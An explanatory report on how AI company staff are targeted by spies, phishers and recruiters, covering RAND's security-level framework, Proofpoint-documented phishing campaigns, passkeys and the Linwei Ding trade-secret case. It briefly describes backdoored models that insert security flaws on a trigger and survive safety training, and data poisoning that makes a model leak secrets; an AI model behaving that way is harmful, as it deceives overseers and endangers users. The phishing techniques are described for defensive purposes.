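# Protecting AI Company Staff from Coercion, Extortion and Espionage, and Reporting Threats to Government

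## Who is targeted, by whom, and for what access

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, build the most capable AI systems, which the industry calls frontier models. Their staff can access software and know-how that would take a rival years and billions of dollars to reproduce. That gives foreign intelligence services, competing firms and criminals a reason to befriend, deceive, pay or threaten them. Security specialists use the term human intelligence for getting secrets through people rather than by hacking computers.

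Most employees of an AI company are of little use to an adversary. Key personnel are the staff whose access, knowledge or authority would let an adversary steal, alter or disable an important AI system. They are easier to identify by what they could hand over than by job title, since a junior engineer with an administrator's password may matter more than a vice president.

### What a person could hand over

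The most obvious thing to steal is a copy of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without restrictions or monitoring. Engineers who train models or run them for customers, and staff who maintain the storage, often have access to the systems that hold the weights. RAND, a US nonprofit research organization, pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the size of a frontier model helps defenders, because it fills terabytes and a company can watch for or block a copy that large.

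Researchers can reveal algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems, in conversation without accessing any files. Executives also know some of these insights, and former employees still know them after they leave.

Other staff can change a model. They choose its training data, adjust its behavior after training, or maintain its safeguards (the filters and trained refusals that stop it from helping with tasks such as building a weapon). An adversary who controls one of these people may gain more by making the model fail or leak information on command than by stealing a copy.

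Security administrators may know little about AI, but they control accounts, keys and logs, so they can give someone else access and erase the record of it. Attackers can also target them outside the office. In a case RAND cites, attackers hacked the home computer of an employee at LastPass, a password-manager company, and took the corporate vault.

Staff who work with government customers are also targets. Some install and maintain models on government systems. Others know only which agency uses which model and whom to call there, but even that would help someone impersonate the company.

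### Who wants it

Intelligence services can want all of these things, and they are the most patient. They can train an agent for years before the agent applies for a job, keep up a false romance, or threaten relatives who live within their reach. Competitors mostly want know-how, and their easiest route is to hire someone who has it, which is lawful unless that person brings the former employer's secrets. Profit-seeking criminals want something to sell or a threat that somebody will pay to end. Violent individuals act from a grievance or a cause and may want nothing that the company owns, so a framework about stolen files explains little about their behavior.

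An employee may not know which of these adversaries has approached them. RAND stresses that a recruiter can pose as anyone and fit the story to the target's convictions. If an employee thinks the company should be more open, or that AI should advance more slowly, the recruiter offers a scheme that seems to serve that goal. Many people who would refuse to spy for a foreign state might agree to help someone they believe is a campaigner.

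### Willing, unwitting and coerced insiders

An insider is anyone with authorized access to an organization's systems, premises or secrets, whether or not they mean harm. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) quotes the US government's National Insider Threat Task Force, which defines the threat as the risk that an insider will use authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly," to harm US security, so it includes harm done through carelessness. Official guidance also treats a "special understanding" of an organization as a form of access, and people keep that understanding after they leave.

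A willing insider knowingly chooses to help an adversary. Robert Hanssen, who spied from inside the FBI, claimed he did it purely for money. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside US intelligence for well over a decade, objected to US policy in Central America. An unwitting insider helps without knowing it, by opening a false login page or revealing too much in reply to a friendly question. A coerced insider helps because of a threat.

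The official distinction between witting and unwitting insiders does not fit coerced insiders well, because they know what is happening but have not chosen it. An honest engineer will pass screening for greed, debt or disloyalty, but that screening does nothing to help her if a stranger threatens her mother. Unlike a willing insider, she may also want to be stopped.

An employee who is first deceived into helping an adversary can later be coerced into continuing. RAND describes an adversary who persuades an employee to copy a single file as a harmless favor, then reveals that doing so was a serious offense and threatens to report the employee unless they do more favors.

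### RAND's framework

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 study, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, six government specialists in information security, and two people who worked on insider threats. With their help, RAND listed attack vectors, meaning methods that bring an attacker closer to a model's weights. It included a method if it found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that never became public.

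The list has 38 attack vectors in nine categories, most of which concern software, networks, buildings and suppliers. The human-intelligence category has five entries:

- bribes and cooperation, which include unpaid favors and help from employees with a cause or a grudge;
- extortion;
- candidate placement, in which an adversary gets its own agent hired;
- organizational leverage, in which an investor or partner uses a financial or legal hold on the company to get access;
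- organizationally approved access, in which some of the company's own leaders knowingly let the outsider in.

RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) and defined five matching security levels (SL). A system at a given level can probably withstand the attacker class with the same number, although for the top level RAND says only that this "could plausibly be claimed."

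| Attacker class | Rough upper limit of one operation | Typical actors | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; also insiders | Criminal hacker groups, industrial spies, terrorist organizations, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
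| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state support | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, with state support | The most capable states, on their top priorities | SL5 |

Insiders first appear at OC3. RAND says that SL2 does not cover them, even though they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company that meets SL2 is therefore not claiming to be protected if someone bribes or intimidates one of its engineers. SL3 introduces the first substantial protections against insiders: fewer people with access to the weights, software that makes the weights hard to copy, an insider-threat program, and multi-party authorization, which requires two or more people to approve a sensitive action.

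RAND's five-level scale fits hacking better than threats, because it ranks attackers by money, skill and time, and threatening someone at home takes very little of any of these. RAND notes that even minor criminals can find out where a person lives and threaten to stab them. The study's experts largely agreed about digital attacks but gave widely varying ratings for human intelligence, though they agreed that insiders are a significant risk. The study covers only theft of model weights, so the five levels do not measure how well a company is protected against an employee who tampers with a model.

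### Knowledge that fits in a conversation

In July 2026 RAND extended the framework from weights to know-how in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026). The researchers kept the nine categories and five attacker classes, consulted 20 experts around a workshop in May 2025, and identified 44 attack vectors. Six are new and specific to insights: elicitation, former employees, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, looking over somebody's shoulder, and poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets. The researchers also dropped several of the original 38 vectors and added others, including seduction, so the 44 are not simply the original list plus these six.

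Insights such as training methods are worth stealing because they can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one working model. Across language models released from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A thief needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen method, but one who lacks them can still sell it to someone who has them.

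Algorithmic secrets are also hard to guard because their value has little to do with their size. The transformer's attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, is compact enough that workshop participants thought a similar idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. An alarm designed to detect terabytes leaving the network would not detect that kind of leak. The same training method may exist in code, in an internal document and in an employee's memory, so even if the code and document are secure, the employee could still reveal it in conversation at a conference.

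This is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues emphasize elicitation, which means drawing out sensitive information through seemingly innocent conversation. AI research has a culture of open technical discussion, and researchers may not know which details their employer considers secret. Workshop participants named human intelligence as the highest-priority threat category. They also judged that attackers of every class, including amateurs, could feasibly use some methods, such as social engineering (tricking people into giving up access) and the use of former employees.

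For those ratings, each expert gave a yes-or-no judgment on each method, and the researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that most participants thought the method could work, which is weaker evidence than a measured success rate.

The study's main remedy is compartmentalization, which means that fewer people know the whole of an idea and it is written down in fewer places. At the upper levels, the remedy also includes restrictions on researchers' travel and communication and government-standard personnel vetting, so it disrupts ordinary research more.

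### What has happened to AI staff, and what is inference

In February 2025 the US Justice Department announced a new indictment of a Chinese national over an alleged plan to steal proprietary AI technology from his employer. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, he worked for a major US technology firm, uploaded its technical information and left to start his own company.

For the other human methods, the two RAND studies use examples from outside AI. Their bribery cases include two US Navy sailors arrested in 2023 for passing military information to China. For extortion, they cite an accusation that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. Their planted insiders include Kim Philby, the Soviet agent inside British intelligence. The case closest to an AI company is that of Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola software engineer accused of sending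 confidential material to China. Neither study names an AI researcher who was seduced, blackmailed or pumped for secrets at a conference. They rely on expert opinion for those methods, some of it from people who run security at frontier companies and may know of cases they cannot discuss.

Cases involving sailors and intelligence officers seem relevant to AI engineers, since the methods depend on human weaknesses rather than the victim's job. They support the claim that such approaches can work on AI staff, but they are almost no evidence of how often anyone tries. The public record is a poor check on frequency, because many of RAND's national-security interviewees said that the vast majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public, a claim outsiders can neither verify nor dismiss.

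### From a company laptop to a classified network

An employee's access matters more once the military depends on the same models. The US Defense Department grades its cloud systems by Impact Level, and Levels 6 and 7 hold classified data. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) reports that on May 1, 2026 the department announced agreements with seven companies to put commercial AI on Level 6 and 7 systems: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

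Anthropic was missing because it had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department had labeled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic is fighting that label in court. By then, its models were already deeply integrated into military systems. In September, Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

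GenAI.mil, the department's chat platform, is a separate, much larger and unclassified deployment. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes a Level 5 system meant for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It had 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). In September, it had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) gives a better idea of how many people use it heavily.

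An employee at a supplier could compromise these systems in two ways. The first is to alter a model before delivery, so that the change enters a classified network through the approved route despite the network's isolation. Such a change could persist. In Anthropic research cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, models with a planted trigger inserted security flaws into the code they wrote once the year changed from 2023 to 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. The second is to copy the weights, which would give an adversary a model closely related to the military's to probe at leisure for weaknesses. Both routes are inferences from how the systems work. No public case shows an adversary reaching a classified network through an AI company's staff, and the military's own testing might catch an altered model.

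Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had relied on a single model, and the department now wants several. Using several limits the damage if one supplier is compromised, but it also means that more companies have staff worth targeting, including some companies with little experience guarding government secrets. Nvidia and the startup Reflection had not done classified work before, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026).

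## Phishing and impersonation

An adversary may be able to get what an AI engineer can access, without the engineer's cooperation, by taking over the engineer's account or laptop for an afternoon. The usual method is phishing, in which an attacker sends a message under a false identity to make the recipient reveal a password, open a harmful file or approve a login. Most phishing goes to thousands of strangers at once. In spear phishing, the attacker picks a few people and writes to them about their own work. Two spear phishing campaigns against people in AI are public. One targeted staff of an AI company in May 2024, and the other targeted AI policy experts in 2026.

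### The stages of an operation

The 2026 campaign became public at the start of October, when the US email-security company Proofpoint published *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026). *Hallucinating Credibility* describes a group that Proofpoint calls TA419 and considers aligned with China.

An attacker first chooses targets and finds a way to reach them. This is easy with people in AI, because their papers, talks and online profiles show what they work on and often include an email address. TA419 chose experts on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy.

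The attacker then impersonates someone the target will trust. From July 8, 2026, TA419 impersonated Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House's science and technology office, and later Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist who specializes in foreign policy. An AI policy expert might be pleased to hear from either, but might not know them well enough to notice that the tone was wrong.

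According to Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026), the first message contained no malicious links. It only invited the target to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to contribute to a Senate committee's report on AI export controls. A mail filter that looks for dangerous links would not flag such an email. If the target replies, the next message also comes from someone they have already corresponded with, rather than a stranger.

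Only people who replied received a link. It led first to a site that checked whether the visitor was human, which also tends to keep out automated security scanners. The visitor then reached an imitation of OneDrive, Microsoft's file-sharing service, with a list of documents. Clicking on a document opened what looked like a separate Chrome window with a Microsoft login. The window was a picture inside the web page, which the attackers made with a free tool called Frameless BitB. The address at the top of the window was part of the picture, so checking it would not have shown users which site they were on.

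In the last stage, the attackers use the victim's session, meaning the period when a service treats a browser as logged in. TA419's software gave the attackers a live view of each victim's progress and automatically accepted Microsoft's "Keep me signed in" option, which makes a stolen session last longer. An attacker with an open session can read email and shared documents, see who talks to whom, and write to colleagues from the victim's own account. Changing the password may not remove the attacker, so the company should also cancel all open sessions.

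### Why one-time codes fail and passkeys work

After a successful login, the service sends the browser a session cookie, a short piece of data that the browser presents with every later request so that the user does not have to log in again. Whoever holds the cookie can use the account until the cookie expires or the service cancels it. TA419 tried to get it by relaying the victim's login to Microsoft, which security specialists call an adversary-in-the-middle attack:

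1. The victim types a password into the false page, and the attacker's server immediately passes it to the real Microsoft login.
2. Microsoft accepts the password and asks for a second proof, such as a code from the user's phone. The false page shows the victim the same request.
3. The victim enters the code, and the attacker's server forwards it before it expires.
4. Microsoft finds that the password and the code are both correct, and sends the session cookie to the computer that supplied them, which belongs to the attacker.

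A one-time code proves only that whoever submitted it has the user's phone or is in contact with someone who does. It doesn't record the page where the user typed it, so Microsoft cannot tell from the code whether someone relayed it. A shorter expiry time would help little, because the relay takes seconds. Asking the user to tap "approve" on a phone has the same weakness, since a victim who is logging in expects that request. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*, the login also passes conditional access checks, the extra rules an employer can set for logins.

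Attackers can relay a login without a state's resources. *PROOFPOINT IMPERSONATION* (2025), an April security alert from the University of California, San Francisco, describes a ready-made phishing service that steals Microsoft 365 logins and cookies. Attackers had used it to send fake security notices in Proofpoint's name.

A passkey replaces the password and code with a secret that the user never sees or types. When the user sets one up, their device creates two mathematically linked keys. It gives the public key to the service, keeps the private key, and records which web address the pair belongs to. At each login:

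1. The service sends a random number, called a challenge.
2. The browser adds the address of the page it is actually displaying.
3. The device looks for a passkey that belongs to that address and, if it finds one, uses the private key to sign the challenge together with the address.
4. The service checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the address is its own.

On a false page, the process stops at the third step. The browser reports the attacker's address, the device has no passkey for it, and the attacker has nothing to relay. If a faulty device signed anyway, Microsoft would reject the signature because it would cover the wrong address. The fake Chrome window doesn't change this, because the browser takes the address from its own connection, not from what the page displays. ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* uses Proofpoint's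 term for this property, "origin-bound," where the origin is the site's true address.

### The May 2024 campaign against AI staff

The earlier campaign targeted people's computers instead of their logins. In May 2024, Proofpoint's *Security Brief* described emails to fewer than ten people, who all appeared to be directly connected to one leading US AI organization. The sender used a free email account, claimed to have problems with an AI tool, and asked to be put in touch with "technical personnel." An attached file supposedly gave the details.

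Proofpoint did not name the organization at the time, as Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) noted. On October 9, 2024, OpenAI disclosed an attempt to phish its employees, according to Fiegerman's *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (2024). The month, the malware and the attachment name, "some problems.zip," all match, so the unnamed organization was almost certainly OpenAI.

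According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), named after the hacking group, anyone who opened the attachment would have seen a document listing apparent ChatGPT error messages. In the background, the attachment would have installed SugarGh0st RAT, a program that lets an attacker run commands on the computer, take screenshots and copy data. Proofpoint found that the program could also record keystrokes. On an engineer's laptop, it might have exposed code, internal documents and passwords to other systems.

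OpenAI learned of the attack from an outside source, whose security team had seen the emails going to employees' corporate and personal accounts. The company contacted the people it believed the group had targeted and found that its existing controls had kept the emails out of their corporate mail. It concluded that it had blocked the emails before they reached employee inboxes, but it does not report what happened to those sent to personal accounts, which its filters could not have stopped.

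The evidence about who was responsible is moderate. Cisco Talos, the security research group that first reported the malware in 2023, had suggested that the operators spoke Chinese. Proofpoint found similar traces of the language in the group's earlier campaigns, but said in May 2024 that it had nothing further to strengthen the attribution. The malware is a modified version of an old, widely available program, and one of the files had appeared in unrelated attacks, so the attackers can't be identified from the tools alone. OpenAI called the group "suspected China-based", based on an assessment by a source it did not name.

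Proofpoint judged that the attackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI. The choice of victims, the lure about a specific AI tool and the request for technical staff all support this. Proofpoint also noted that the campaign coincided with a May 8 Reuters report on US plans to limit Chinese access to the technology. The timing is weaker evidence, because Proofpoint first saw the malicious files that same day, so the article is very unlikely to have prompted the operation. The same malware had also appeared in attacks on a US telecommunications company, an international media organization and a South Asian government body. The public account doesn't show whether the attackers were after model weights, algorithmic insights or something else.

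### TA419 and the experts around the laboratories

TA419 has tried to steal the passwords of people at US and Japanese think tanks, defense contractors, universities and law firms since at least April 2025. In February 2026, it posed as a senior Anthropic employee and emailed an AI policy analyst at a US think tank with the subject line "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude." Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon at the time made the request plausible. The emails in Parker's and Crebo-Rediker's names followed in July.

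The hackers targeted fewer than ten people at a handful of organizations. Proofpoint did not name them, but a Reuters story published by KSL, *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*, identified one as Alex Engler, a former White House official who now heads a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. Someone posing as Parker emailed Engler an invitation to join an AI policy project. He thought the email seemed slightly off, asked others in the field, and realized the sender was an impostor. Parker told Reuters that Engler was one of two people who had received such messages in early July.

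All the known targets of the AI-themed emails worked on policy, and none worked at an AI laboratory. This fits Proofpoint's view of the motive, which KSL quotes as "an intelligence interest in U.S. policymaking rather than technology theft alone." Proofpoint's analyst Mark Kelly told ITPro that the group was extending its interest in defense and foreign policy. The campaign is therefore weak evidence that TA419 wants model weights.

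AI companies still have reason to care about it, because someone used an employee's identity against an outsider and the employee may have had no way of knowing. Policy experts also correspond with people at AI companies, so an attacker could use an expert's stolen mailbox to work out whom to approach next and whom to impersonate. This last point is an inference, and no public evidence shows that TA419 has used a mailbox this way.

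Proofpoint based its attribution on the group's malware, its internet infrastructure and its targets, which match the priorities of Chinese intelligence. Using the targets as evidence is partly circular, because they help identify the group as Chinese, which is then used to explain why it chose them. Otto (2026), in *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation*, notes that Proofpoint did not directly link the activity to the Chinese government, which has repeatedly denied conducting cyber espionage.

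Impersonation alone doesn't identify the attacker, because many groups pose as experts and officials. *Chinese cyber actors impersonate House committee chair*, a briefing by the law firm Paul Hastings, describes Iranian hackers who pose as scholars, sometimes inventing several people for the same email conversation, and North Koreans who pose as reporters asking for comment. The briefing and Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025) both cover the impersonation of Representative John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China. Suspected Chinese hackers wrote in his name to US agencies, law firms, think tanks and at least one foreign government.

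Otto notes that Proofpoint did not say whether TA419 got into any account, so the public doesn't know how well the group's emails worked. Engler, who wasn't fooled, is the only target whose outcome is on record. His case may not be typical, because people who spot a fake are more willing to talk to reporters than people who fall for one.

### Personal accounts, fake recruiters and cloned voices

The 2024 emails to personal accounts fit a wider pattern of contact outside work channels. In December 2025, the FBI warned that impostors had been posing as senior US officials since at least 2023, and that their targets included officials' relatives and personal acquaintances. The impostors used encrypted messaging apps to discuss current events, ask about US policy, propose meetings, or request money and copies of personal documents. An employer's mail filter does not screen messages on these apps.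 The FBI's warning concerns government officials, but AI staff and their families use the same apps.

A fake recruiter has an even better reason to use a personal account, since few people discuss a new job through their current employer's email. While investigating SweetSpecter, OpenAI found that someone had used ChatGPT accounts connected to the group to request variations on a job recruitment message. This shows that the group was preparing such an approach, but not that it tried one on AI engineers, because OpenAI did not say who was meant to receive the message. Catching fake job applicants is a matter for vetting.

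The same accounts asked ChatGPT which themes would interest government employees and which attachment names would get past filters. OpenAI judged that its models gave the group no abilities it could not have found elsewhere. That judgment comes from the company that sells the models and concerns the models of 2024, which were much weaker than today's. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes another set of banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to support phishing. Their activity overlapped with that of known hacking groups and looked consistent with what Chinese intelligence would want. The email address behind at least one account had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

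These cases show that hackers use AI for this work, but not how much it helps them. OpenAI's 2024 account does not report how often messages written with ChatGPT succeeded. AI probably helps most by reducing the labor involved. A spear-phishing email used to require someone who wrote good English and had researched the target. A language model can now do much of that writing and research for many targets.

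Software can also imitate a person's voice from a recording, and many AI researchers and executives have hours of talks and interviews online, so a familiar voice on the phone is no longer good proof of identity. The published accounts of SweetSpecter's and TA419's approaches describe only emails, though, and don't measure how often a cloned voice would deceive AI staff. Callers can also do a lot of damage without cloning a voice. MITRE's *Social Engineering*, an entry in a reference catalog of hacking methods, lists attackers who phoned employees while posing as IT support. Few employees know what their help desk sounds like, so these callers don't need to imitate a particular person.

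### Which defenses work, and what they miss

Passkeys appear to be the best defense against false login pages because their design protects even users who don't notice that a page is false. Microsoft and Proofpoint both recommend them. But passkeys protect an account only if the company also turns off weaker login options. If an employee can still log in with a password and a code, an attacker can use a false page to collect those instead.

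Attackers can also phish without a false login page. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Hackers use fake OpenAI, SpaceX, and Anthropic event invites* covered a campaign against employees' work accounts. One fake event promised three free months of ChatGPT Pro, according to Arab48's *مؤتمرات وهمية* (2026). Visitors who chose to register with a Microsoft account received a code and instructions to enter it on Microsoft's real website. The code belonged to a login the attackers had started, so a visitor who entered it and approved the request gave them access to the account.

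This trick, called device-code phishing, abuses a feature meant for devices such as televisions, on which typing a password is awkward. A passkey does not prevent it, because the victim is on the real Microsoft site and uses the passkey to approve the attacker's login. A company can block the attack by disabling device-code logins for everyone who does not need them.

Attackers can also get around a passkey through the help desk. MITRE records that Scattered Spider, a criminal group, got help-desk staff to reset passwords and the tokens used for multifactor login. An attacker who persuades the help desk that they are an engineer with a lost phone may be able to register their own passkey. Resets for key personnel therefore need a stricter check than a phone call. Passkeys also don't protect against malware such as SugarGh0st, because an attacker who controls a laptop can use whatever its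 owner has already logged in to.

The one documented success of mail filtering in protecting AI staff came in 2024, when OpenAI blocked emails carrying a file that closely resembled malware researchers had publicly described six months earlier. That resemblance made the emails relatively easy to catch. TA419's opening messages contained no file or link for a filter to detect. OpenAI also needed the outside tip to learn that a specific group was targeting specific employees, including at addresses the company does not monitor. This is good evidence for sharing information between companies, although such sharing depends on someone else seeing the attack first.

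The remaining defense is to verify the sender's identity through a separate channel, which Proofpoint advised, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Engler did something similar, and it worked. The check should use a phone number or address that the target already had, since the attacker controls any contact details in the email. The check also needs to be a habit, because a well-made fake will not feel "off." Building that habit is one purpose of staff training.

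Checking identity also helps against elicitation, which technical defenses cannot stop because the attacker only needs the target to answer questions. An analyst who gave the supposed Anthropic employee frank views on the military's use of Claude would have revealed useful information without seeing a login page.

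## Recruitment through friendship, money and romance

An adversary who wants a steady supply of an AI company's secrets needs to win over an insider, which takes longer than getting a policy analyst to share their views in one frank email. Intelligence officers usually describe this work as a cycle of five stages: spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting and handling. Competitors and criminals can follow the same stages, even if they don't use these names.

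### The recruitment cycle

| Stage | What the recruiter does | What the target sees | What can interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting | Looks for people with useful access in papers, conference programs and online profiles | Nothing, or a connection request | Less public detail about who works on what |
| Assessing | Learns what the person wants, fears or resents | Friendly questions about work and life | Mentioning the new contact to a colleague or the security team |
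| Developing | Builds trust and asks for small, harmless favors | A friend, a partner, a mentor or a paying client | Checking the person's story and reporting the contact |
| Recruiting | Asks for something forbidden and offers something in return | A proposal, often with a false account of who is behind it | Refusing and reporting at once |
| Handling | Sets tasks, pays, and arranges secret ways to communicate | Instructions, and a relationship that is hard to leave | Limits on access, monitoring, and a safe way to come forward |

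Suppose an engineer gives a talk on training methods, and a consultant she has never heard of offers her $500 to summarize some published papers. He likes the summary and pays more for another. Next he asks for her opinion on which published methods the leading companies actually use, and then for an internal document. Each request goes only a little further than the last, and by the time he asks for the document, she has been taking his money for months.

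Developing is often the longest stage and usually the best one to interrupt. Until near the end, the engineer has broken no serious rule and would face only some embarrassment if she reported the consultant. Once she has handed over the document, reporting him means confessing, and he can threaten to expose her. An early report also protects her colleagues, because a recruiter who fails with one engineer may try the same story on another.

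Aliia Roza, who describes herself as a former Russian intelligence trainee, described a romantic version of this sequence to the New York Post. In her account, which Mint's *How Russian spies lured Silicon Valley insiders* repeats, the agent appears in the target's life seven times, perhaps at his gym or coffee shop, before speaking to him. She invents mutual acquaintances, flatters him and tells a story of hardship that makes him want to rescue her. She then persuades him that his boss and colleagues don't value him. If he still won't provide the information she wants, she threatens to disappear.

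Roza is a weak source on Silicon Valley. She says she had fewer than ten missions, mostly in Europe and the United Kingdom, and never spied on Americans. She now works as a public speaker and coach, so a dramatic past helps her get work. The number seven deserves no weight. Her point about turning the target against his colleagues is more useful, because colleagues are the most likely to notice that something is wrong.

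### Elicitation and recruitment

Elicitation can use only the early stages of the cycle. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes a training scenario that OpenAI has given its staff. In it, a spy regularly turns up with a child at a San Francisco playground, befriends an employee who is also a parent, and asks about work while making small talk. Although the scenario is not a documented incident, it shows that elicitation is hard to detect because the employee never agrees to anything and may never learn what happened.

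A recruited employee agrees to help and knows that she is giving away something she shouldn't, even if the recruiter has lied about who will receive it. Investigators can therefore look for things she has to hide, such as payments, copied files or meetings she can't explain. A chat at a playground leaves no such evidence. An employee who unwittingly gives away secrets in one has also usually committed no crime, since the law on stealing trade secrets punishes people who do it knowingly.

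Elicitation can be enough to obtain an algorithmic insight, but to copy model weights an adversary must either get someone to act deliberately or take over an employee's computer or account.

### Linwei Ding at Google

The February 2025 indictment that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cited has since led to a trial. The defendant, Linwei Ding, joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the supercomputers that train its AI models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 21, 2022, to May 2, 2023. The original indictment of March 2024 alleged that he copied the files' contents into Apple's Notes program and converted the notes to PDFs, which made the uploads harder to detect.

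The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics processors, a custom networking component, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. A rival could use them to build better machines for training its own models, but not to run one of Google's. Published counts range from more than 500 files to more than 1,000. The often-cited figure of 2,000 is a page count.

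Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Rongshu, an early-stage Chinese company, offered Ding a job as chief technology officer several months after the uploads began. NDTV Profit reports that he was in talks about such a job by around June 2022. Prosecutors said he visited Rongshu in late 2022 and joined its meetings with investors. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, and circulated a document that proposed to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform. He also applied to a Chinese government-backed program for attracting technology talent. He didn't tell Google about either company, and while he was in China an intern used his Google badge to make him appear to be at the office.

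Google did not stop the first year of uploads. According to the indictment, the company noticed new uploads in December 2023, and Ding told its investigator that he wanted evidence of his work there. Late that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. Its staff then searched his network activity, found the earlier uploads, and discovered security footage of someone else scanning his badge. By then Ding had downloaded the material to his own computer.

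In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reported that an FBI official called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

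On August 20, less than seven months after the verdict, a federal judge threw out the espionage part of Ding's conviction, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to the government-backed program later in 2023, which may be why his application was not enough to sustain the charge.

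The trade-secret convictions stand. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release, saying the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Some press accounts, including IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), still report the espionage verdict as if it stood.

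Ding's case doesn't fit the recruitment cycle well. His uploads began before the reported offer, so the offer can't have prompted them, although he may already have been hoping for one. According to Mint, the prosecution's case concerned an engineer seeking investors and government funding, not one whom an intelligence officer had cultivated. A security team that relied on staff to report suspicious approaches would have heard nothing from him. The warning signs were his undeclared outside jobs, the files going to a personal account, and the use of his badge at Google while he was in China.

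### The stranger at the gym

Another Google engineer did report an approach. The New York Times published his story on December 2, 2026, without naming him. He works in Google's AI division, and IANS reports that a woman approached him earlier that year at an Equinox gym in New York. She said she came from a small California town near where he grew up. According to Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*, she also claimed to share his passion for climbing. He turned down a dinner invitation but met her again the next day near his hotel.

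He told the Times that something "felt off." He reported her to Google's security team, which later told him that she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account to the newspaper.

If Google was right, this was a honey trap, a romantic or sexual approach meant to obtain secrets or blackmail material. Someone would have done the spotting and assessing before the engineer saw her. A hometown and a hobby are often easy to find online, and a stranger can use both to keep a conversation going.

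They prove little by themselves, though, because people who are attracted to each other look for things in common. Google may have had better evidence, such as a false identity or a similar report from a colleague, but neither IANS nor Key4biz gives Google's reasons or identifies an employer for the woman. "Most likely a spy" is the judgment of a company's security team, not a court. The engineer didn't need to settle the question himself. He had nothing to confess when he reported her, and left the checking to people who could compare his story with others.

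### Jensen Huang and Alice Huang

Nvidia designs the chips that many AI companies use to train their models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, knows the company's customers and plans, and has close relations with the US officials who decide where it may sell its chips.

On October 29, the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was passing information to Beijing. IANS's *US lawmakers seek Nvidia answers on China claims* notes that the newspaper could not establish what information she had passed or how valuable it was to China. The Times also reported that officials initially believed Jensen Huang did not know about her alleged intelligence activities.

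Three House committee chairmen then asked Jensen Huang for a briefing. In their letter, they described her as "a publicly reported" Chinese intelligence asset, according to The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Seek Closed-Door Briefing From Jensen Huang* (2026). That wording relies on the press reports and adds no evidence to them. In the letter, the chairmen did not accuse Huang or Nvidia of wrongdoing.

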